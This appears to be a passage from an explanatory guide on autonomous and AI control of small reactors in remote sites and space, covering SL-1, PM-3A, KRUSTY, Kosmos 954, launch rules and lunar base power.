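On the night of 3 January 1961, three operators were preparing SL-1 to restart after a holiday shutdown. They had to reconnect the control rods to their motors, which meant lifting the central rod about 10 cm by hand. One of them lifted it about 50 cm. That added roughly 2.4% of reactivity, almost four times the margin that delayed neutrons provide, and the power rose to nearly 20,000 MW within a few thousandths of a second. Steam formed so violently that the reactor vessel jumped almost three metres. All three men died, and investigators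 never established why the operator raised the rod so far.

The remote site protected the public but not the rescuers. The building held most of the radioactive material, although it was not designed as a containment, and nobody lived close enough to receive a harmful dose from the rest. Radiation inside the building was so strong that rescuers could stay for only about a minute at a time, and 22 people received doses of roughly 30 to 270 mSv during the rescue and clean-up.

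The motors were disconnected, so an AI could not have caused this accident, and the limits on motor speed suggested in Step 1 would not have prevented it. The design was dangerous because one rod could add so much reactivity. Later designers made sure that a reactor would stay shut down even with its most powerful rod fully removed. An unattended reactor needs that protection too, because maintenance crews will sometimes handle its rods directly.

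### A reactor in Antarctica

From 1962 the US Navy ran the PM-3A reactor at McMurdo Station in Antarctica. It produced about 1.8 MW of electricity, and its heat output was close to that of the example microreactor. It needed a team of 25, according to The Conversation's *Remembering Antarctica's nuclear past with 'Nukey Poo'*. During a routine inspection, staff found wet insulation, which meant salts might be cracking the steel. The Navy closed the plant in September 1972, partly because of that risk and partly because of cost.

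A controller that monitored only power, pressure and temperature would probably not have detected the wet insulation. The owner of an unattended plant can install moisture sensors, but only if the designers anticipated that fault.

The Antarctic Treaty bans the disposal of radioactive waste on the continent, so the Navy shipped the reactor and the soil around it to the United States. *Atomic energy for Antarctica*, a history of the project, puts the amount of contaminated hillside removed at 12,200 tonnes. The contamination was probably less serious than that figure suggests. *How Clean is Clean*, from the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, reports that the planners removed soil with more than 10 picocuries of caesium per gram. That threshold was 200 times stricter than the transport limit they had first considered, and contamination at that level was hard to distinguish from the worldwide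 fallout from weapons tests.

People disagree about how well the plant ran. Former operators, quoted anonymously in Atomic Insights' *Letter from the Editor*, deny that it had a history of fires and radiation leaks, though they are not neutral. The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Public Advisory* warns that the plant may have affected people stationed at McMurdo or at New Zealand's Scott Base, 3 km away, but adds that the US Department of Defense assessed the risk to them as low.

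The people closest to PM-3A were those it supplied, and no town was within thousands of kilometres. The Navy still had to spend years cleaning up the contamination, because a treaty protected the land. An owner who picks a remote site should therefore budget for cleanup, even if the risk to the public is small (Step 6 covers what the owner owes to people who live nearby).

### The microreactors that started in 2026

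Four new US reactor designs achieved a chain reaction in June and early July 2026. Antares Nuclear's Mark-0 was first, followed later in June by Valar Atomics' Ward 250, which the US Air Force had flown to Utah. Deployable Energy's Unity was third, meeting the government's goal of three by 4 July, according to World Nuclear News' *Criticality for third US reactor ahead of 4 July deadline* (2026). Aalo's reactor was fourth.

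Mark-0 and Ward 250 both started up at zero power. *Antares Mark-0 Becomes First Advanced Nuclear Reactor to Achieve Criticality* (Patel, 2026) quotes the director of Idaho National Laboratory as saying that the chain reaction in Mark-0 ran "at essentially no measurable energy output". Such a test confirms that the designers calculated the core correctly. But it provides no evidence about running unattended, because a core that makes almost no heat doesn't test the cooling and leaves almost no decay heat or radioactive fragments behind.

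Antares has the clearest plans for remote use. Heat pipes will cool its reactor. Each is a sealed tube in which liquid sodium boils at the hot end, condenses at the cool end and flows back without a pump. The company has run an electrically heated copy at full power for over six months and plans its first deployments, for defence and space customers, in 2028. Westinghouse promotes another heat-pipe design, eVinci, for mines and remote communities. It would produce about 5 MW of electricity for eight years or more between refuellings. Sealed cores would spare owners most of the visits that make unattended plants risky, but by July neither company had shown that its reactor could produce power with nobody on site.

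### Too far away for a joystick

A repair crew may never be able to reach a reactor in space, and controlling it from Earth is slow. A command to the Moon and the reply take about 2.6 seconds in total, while a signal to Mars takes 3 to 22 minutes each way. The Sun also disrupts radio contact with Mars for about two weeks every two years.

The United States has put one reactor into space (K&L Gates, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026). SNAP-10A went into orbit about 1,300 km up in April 1965 and started on a command from the ground. It produced about 500 watts of electricity, and its chain reaction largely regulated itself. After 43 days, an electrical fault elsewhere in the spacecraft produced false commands that shut the reactor down permanently. A copy on the ground ran for more than 10,000 hours. The reactor in orbit was working well when the electronics failed, which is a reason to be careful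 about adding more complicated electronics.

The best evidence for a self-regulating space reactor comes from KRUSTY, which NASA and the US Department of Energy tested in Nevada on 20 March 2018. *Results of the KRUSTY Nuclear System Test* (Poston, Gibson and colleagues, 2020) describes a reactor that produced up to 5 kW of heat from highly enriched uranium. Eight sodium heat pipes carried the heat away, two to Stirling engines, which turn heat into motion and then electricity, and six to simulators that removed heat as an engine would. An operator changed the reactivity by raising or lowering a reflector that bounced neutrons back into the core.

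During the 28-hour run, the team imposed a series of changes and faults, and left the reflector alone except where the table says otherwise.

| What the team did | How the reactor responded |
|---|---|
| Drew about a quarter less heat | Power fell from 2.75 to 2.05 kW |
| Nearly doubled the heat drawn by the simulators | Power rose from 2.75 to 4.05 kW |
| Cut off the cooling at one heat pipe | The fuel beside it warmed by about 8°C and the opposite side cooled |
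| Cut off a second pipe, on the opposite side | The fuel there warmed by about 12°C |
| Raised the reflector by 1.5 mm | The core settled about 90°C hotter |
| Stopped all active cooling | Power fell to about 1.35 kW, and the hottest reading rose by 11°C |

The reactor settled the same way each time. When the team drew less heat, the fuel warmed and its expansion reduced the power, as at EBR-II. The fuel then cooled slightly too far, which raised the power again. Each swing took about 15 to 20 minutes and was smaller than the last, until the reactor produced as much heat as it was losing.

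The run also tests the formula in Step 1, which divides the reactivity added by the reactivity lost per degree of heating. Lowering the reflector by half a millimetre removed 5.5 cents of reactivity, where a cent is one hundredth of the margin from late neutrons. Each degree was worth about 0.2 cents, so the formula predicted that the core would cool by 27.5°C, and it cooled by about 29°C.

The test's changes to reactivity were milder than its changes to cooling. The operator raised the reflector slowly and paused to keep the power near 5 kW, so the result doesn't show what a sudden movement would do. The team also never cut off two neighbouring heat pipes, because the fuel might have overheated.

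In the planned flight version, a control rod would add about 4 cents per millimetre. By the same formula, a controller that slowly pulled the rod out 25 mm too far would make the core about 500°C hotter, which would melt the fuel if the core started at 800°C. A reactor that can survive a total loss of active cooling could therefore still be damaged by a bad command. But Poston and colleagues note that a low-power reactor on a short mission wouldn't need to move its rod after start-up. The designers could then disconnect the motor permanently, and KRUSTY's results would apply whatever the software did. Disconnecting the motor would also satisfy the definition of autonomous operation in the NRC's proposed Part 57, which excludes active control.

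KRUSTY also produced only about 80 watts of decay heat at shutdown. Poston and colleagues reasonably expect larger versions to regulate their chain reactions in the same way, but the example lunar plant would be 60 times as powerful and would produce 60 times as much decay heat after a run of the same length.

### What NASA plans to launch

NASA's plans for a lunar reactor have become smaller and more definite. In 2025 it wanted a 100 kW (electric) reactor on the Moon by 2030, according to The Space Review. Its current project, Lunar Reactor-1, would supply 20 kW of electricity for at least five years. NASA asked companies on 23 November 2026 for proposals due by 21 December, and wants the reactor ready for launch by 2030, according to Jspace News' *NASA seeks industry partners for a Moon nuclear reactor* (2026). The example plant produces 300 kW of heat and perhaps 75 kW of electricity,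 so its electrical output is between those of the two plans.

NASA aims to launch another reactor earlier, in late 2028, aboard the Mars-bound spacecraft SR-1 Freedom. The reactor would supply 20 kW of electricity to the thrusters, and the spacecraft would also carry three small helicopters. In October NASA (2026) reported new contracts for its power module. According to K&L Gates, the White House also wants a reactor in Earth orbit by 2031. None of these reactors has run yet.

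NASA's late 2025 draft requirements for the lunar reactor include automated operation without real-time commands, the ability to detect, isolate and recover from faults, and restarts without outside power (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *NASA Glenn seeks industry feedback on draft lunar fission power partnership plan*, 2025). For decades, spacecraft have used ordinary software to detect faults and switch to a safe mode, so a company could probably meet these requirements without AI.

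### How the worst accident moves

A reactor on the Moon can't harm anyone on Earth, but an accident during launch could. Companies can launch the reactor before it has ever run at power, when its fuel is only weakly radioactive. If the example plant holds 200 kg of uranium enriched to just under 20%, its fresh fuel has an activity of about 80 billion becquerels. A day after a year-long run, the core's activity would be about 8,000 trillion becquerels, roughly 100,000 times as high.

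The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because a becquerel of uranium does about a thousand times more harm in the lungs than one of iodine-131. But uranium doesn't boil off easily. If the rocket exploded and turned 1% of the fuel into dust fine enough to breathe, a person 4 km downwind on the calm night in Step 2 would receive about 0.05 mSv, half the dose from a chest X-ray.

A launch accident would be worse if the core started up by itself. Water slows neutrons down, which makes them better at splitting uranium, so a core that fell into the sea could begin a chain reaction if water got in. Designers prevent this by locking neutron absorbers inside the core until it reaches space, and no software should be able to unlock them earlier.

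Once a reactor in space has run, the danger is that it will fall back to Earth. The Soviet Union launched more than 30 reactors to power naval radar satellites, which had to fly low to see ships. At the end of each mission, a small rocket was supposed to lift the reactor to a higher orbit, where it would stay for centuries while its radioactivity decayed. This maneuver failed on Kosmos 954.

The Soviet satellite Kosmos 954 had been in orbit for four months when it broke up over northern Canada on 24 January 1978. Its reactor produced about 100 kW of heat and held around 30 kg of highly enriched uranium. Debris fell along a path about 600 km long, and search teams covered 124,000 square kilometres, nearly the area of England. They found a dozen large pieces, ten of them radioactive. The most radioactive piece gave off more than 1 Sv an hour, enough to cause radiation sickness in someone who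 stayed beside it for an hour. The teams recovered at most about 1% of the fuel. Canada billed the Soviet Union for C$6 million and received C$3 million.

The debris injured nobody, mainly because few people live where it landed. That was luck, since the satellite passed over most of the world's cities and nobody could choose where it fell.

Ten years later, a similar failure ended better. Soviet controllers lost contact with Kosmos 1900 in April 1988 and could no longer command it to raise its reactor to a higher orbit. At the end of September, as the satellite sank towards the atmosphere, an automatic system separated the reactor and fired the rocket. The reactor reached a lower orbit than planned, but one high enough to last for centuries. The backup worked without a person or an AI because its designers had decided in advance what it should do in an emergency.

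An assessor should apply Step 1's rule about commands to thrusters as well as control rods. Suppose a spacecraft with SR-1's mass of about 12 tonnes and its 12 kW thruster stayed in SNAP-10A's orbit. A faulty AI could make it spiral down into the atmosphere, but with a thrust of about 0.6 newtons this would take more than four months. People on the ground would have time to notice and stop it, provided they had a separate way to turn the thruster off. A chemical rocket could bring the spacecraft down in minutes, so an AI shouldn't control one powerful enough to do that.

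### Rules for launching a reactor

The United Nations responded to Kosmos 954 with a set of principles, which the General Assembly adopted in 1992. They aren't binding, but they describe when a reactor should run:

- **Start-up:** A reactor should not start until it has reached its working orbit or is on its way to another planet. Its design should prevent a chain reaction before then, even if the rocket explodes or the core falls into water.
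- **Orbit:** A reactor may run in a high enough orbit, or in a low one if the owner moves it to a high orbit afterwards. "High enough" means that most of the radioactivity from split atoms will have died away before the reactor falls.
- **Openness:** The launching state should publish a safety assessment before the launch, warn other states if the reactor is about to fall, and pay for the damage.

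The US rules cover the launch in more detail. The White House's 2019 memorandum *Launch of Spacecraft Containing Space Nuclear Systems* limits the probability that an accident will expose any member of the public to a given radiation dose. The limits apply to the whole mission rather than to each year.

| Dose to a member of the public | Highest probability per mission |
|---|---|
| 0.25 to 50 mSv | 1 in 100 |
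| 50 to 250 mSv | 1 in 10,000 |
| Above 250 mSv | 1 in 100,000 |

The memorandum sorts launches into three tiers. Tier I is for smaller radioactive sources, such as a few of the small plutonium heaters that keep instruments warm. Tier II includes every reactor that uses uranium enriched below 20%. It requires a review by experts from several agencies, but the head of the agency sponsoring the mission, such as NASA, can still approve the launch. Tier III covers launches with at least a one-in-a-million chance of exposing someone to more than 250 mSv, and launches of any reactor with fuel enriched to 20% or more. These need approval from the president or the White House science office.

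The UN principles call for highly enriched uranium, which produces less plutonium as the reactor runs, but the US memorandum makes launches carrying it harder to approve because thieves or other countries could use the fuel in a weapon. SR-1 would use uranium enriched below 20%, which puts it in Tier II unless its safety analysis finds a large enough risk of a high dose.

One commentator, quoted in The Space Review, called the launch approval process "understood, but not fully exercised yet". The process barely addresses autonomy. Reviewers consider accidents that could affect people on Earth, and the memorandum left guidelines for running reactors on the Moon to a later report. A company could therefore win launch approval without showing how well its controller would protect a crew.

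### The lunar plant with nobody near it

Most of the steps are easy for a lunar reactor that powers only instruments and rovers. Once the reactor is on the Moon, nobody on Earth could receive a dose from it, so the limits in Step 3 don't restrict how often its controller may fail. A bad AI could still ruin the reactor and waste years of work, but the owner would bear that loss.

The decay heat is small but still needs careful handling. A day after shutdown, the 300 kW reactor produces 1.3 kW, which three square metres of surface facing the dark sky could radiate at about 50°C. But designers may want to bury the reactor, because soil is a cheap radiation shield. Lunar soil conducts heat even worse than glass wool, so a buried core a metre across could not lose 1.3 kW through it without reaching temperatures that no material survives. The core would need heat pipes leading up to a radiator,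 with enough spares to keep working if a meteoroid hits some of them.

According to the table in Step 7, the plant could run unattended if that cooling works indefinitely and no software can defeat the protection, but NASA should still keep people involved during start-up. Poston and colleagues recommend a human operator for at least the first flight system, especially if some temperature readings look strange, as they expect. The operator would watch the temperature from Earth, move the rod a little, and wait for the core to settle. A delay of 2.6 seconds hardly matters because the swings take 15 to 20 minutes.

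A signal takes 6 to 44 minutes to make the round trip between Earth and Mars. By the time an operator's correction arrived, the reactor's temperature might already be swinging the other way, and the correction would make the swing larger. To start the reactor, the operator would have to make one small change at a time and wait an hour or more before judging each result, which is slow but workable.

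A wrecked core would remain dangerous to anyone who arrived later. A day after shutdown, an unshielded core might give someone 10 metres away as much as 5 Sv an hour. If NASA plans to build a base nearby later, the assessor should treat the site as if people already lived there.

### The lunar plant with a crew

NASA wants a moon base for astronauts by 2032 (Dinner, 2026, *NASA unveils $10 billion in moon base contracts*). With people nearby, the assessor has to consider two accidents, and the one involving radiation is probably less serious.

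The Moon has no air to carry a plume, so the plume formula doesn't apply. The main danger is radiation that travels directly from the core, with no air to absorb it. If the reactor lost its entire shield and then shut down, one day after shutdown someone 1 km away might receive up to 0.5 mSv per hour, or about 12 mSv per day. A hill or crater rim in between would block most of the radiation, and the crew would have time to move behind one.

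The dose limits in Step 7 don't suit astronauts well. Cosmic rays already give a person on the lunar surface about 1.4 mSv a day, so a crew would reach 10 mSv, the limit for remote monitoring, in about a week without any accident. A better comparison for the reactor's dose is NASA's career limit for astronauts, which is 600 mSv.

On the Moon, a loss of power could kill the whole crew, who depend on electricity for air, heat and communications. The reactor has to supply power through at least 14.75 days of darkness, according to EconoTimes' *NASA Seeks 20-Kilowatt Reactor Design for a Future Moon Base* (2026). Keeping the crew alive on 10 kW for that long would take about 3,500 kilowatt-hours. Batteries storing that much energy at 200 watt-hours per kilogram would weigh about 18 tonnes, which is a lot to land on the Moon.

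The method in Step 3 still works if the harm is a blackout instead of a radiation dose. NASA required the companies that fly crews to the International Space Station to keep the chance of losing a crew below 1 in 270 per mission. Suppose NASA accepted the same risk for a half-year stay on the Moon and allowed power failures to account for a tenth of that risk, or 1 in 2,700. If the crew could usually reach a spacecraft and leave, so that only one long blackout in ten killed them, the base could have such a blackout no more than once in 270 stays on average, or once in 135 years.

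By the rule in Step 5, proving that the reactor alone is this reliable would take about 400 years without a failure, and Lunar Reactor-1 only has to last five. A backup that works 99 times out of 100 matters far more than the quality of the controller, because the reactor could then have a long outage once every 16 months, and four years without a failure would be enough to show that it meets this limit. NASA could collect some of that record before the crew arrives, but if the reactor started in 2030, two years without a failure would only show that it fails no more than about three times in two years.

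A second reactor would be a good backup only if one bad update couldn't stop both during the lunar night. The owner could keep the old software on the second reactor until the first had run through several lunar nights on the new version.

The crew also changes what counts as a safe response, because an unnecessary shutdown might harm people more than the suspected fault would, as in the northern village in Step 2. Designers can require two of three sensors to agree, which reduces false alarms, and let the reactor drop to low power instead of stopping. The reactor also needs a safe way to restart, because restarting adds reactivity, the one thing KRUSTY's operators did slowly and by hand.

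The astronauts could repair cables or switch off equipment, but they couldn't go near the core, and running the reactor would be a poor use of their time. In *A Nuclear Reactor for Space Missions Passes Final Major Ground Tests*, KRUSTY's designer David Poston says, "We're not going to have operators there." He doubts that astronauts would want to sit at a control desk all day. The first crewed base would do best with a reactor that regulates itself, operators on Earth who approve any change in reactivity, and a simple way for the crew to lower the power or restart the reactor if they lose contact with Earth. This is remote operation in the sense of Step 7, and the main reason for it is to keep the power on.

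### What is left for an AI to do

The physics of a small reactor can handle most of the events that are too fast for a person on Earth, so distance is a weaker argument for AI control than it seems. KRUSTY adjusted to a total loss of active cooling without any command. The remaining jobs are slow. A reactor of a few hundred kilowatts might need its rods moved once a month or once a year to make up for the fuel it has used, and a 44-minute round trip for a signal to Mars hardly matters for that. If the link is down, the adjustment can usually wait.

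Simple automation can do most of the rest. A small program could move the rod by a fixed step when the temperature drifted too far, and engineers could test every case. Poston and colleagues describe this logic as very simple but still consider it risky for the first reactor of its kind. A neural network would be harder to check and need more computing power. Cosmic rays can also flip bits in its memory, and the chips that resist them best are much slower than ordinary ones.

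An AI would be more useful on the electrical side of the plant. If an engine fails during the lunar night, something has to decide within minutes which equipment to switch off and whether to draw more heat through the remaining pipes. Faults can combine in many ways, and a wrong decision could cut off the crew's air supply. An AI could make these decisions without moving the control rods, and a reactor like KRUSTY would adjust its output to match the demand. When the KRUSTY team drew more power, the fuel cooled by only a few degrees, so even a badly chosen load is unlikely to cause a dangerous surge. The AI would still need a rule it can't override that keeps life support switched on.

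The case for giving an AI more control grows stronger with distance and complexity. A large reactor that drove a spacecraft to the outer planets might have pumps, turbines and several cooling loops, and a signal from Neptune takes about four hours to reach Earth. Operators couldn't help with a fault that developed in 20 minutes, and designers might not be able to list every fault in advance. If the spacecraft carried no people and could not return to Earth, the worst result would be a lost mission, so it would be a fairly safe way to test how well an AI runs a reactor. The experience would apply only partly to plants on Earth, because the AI's mistakes there could harm people living nearby.
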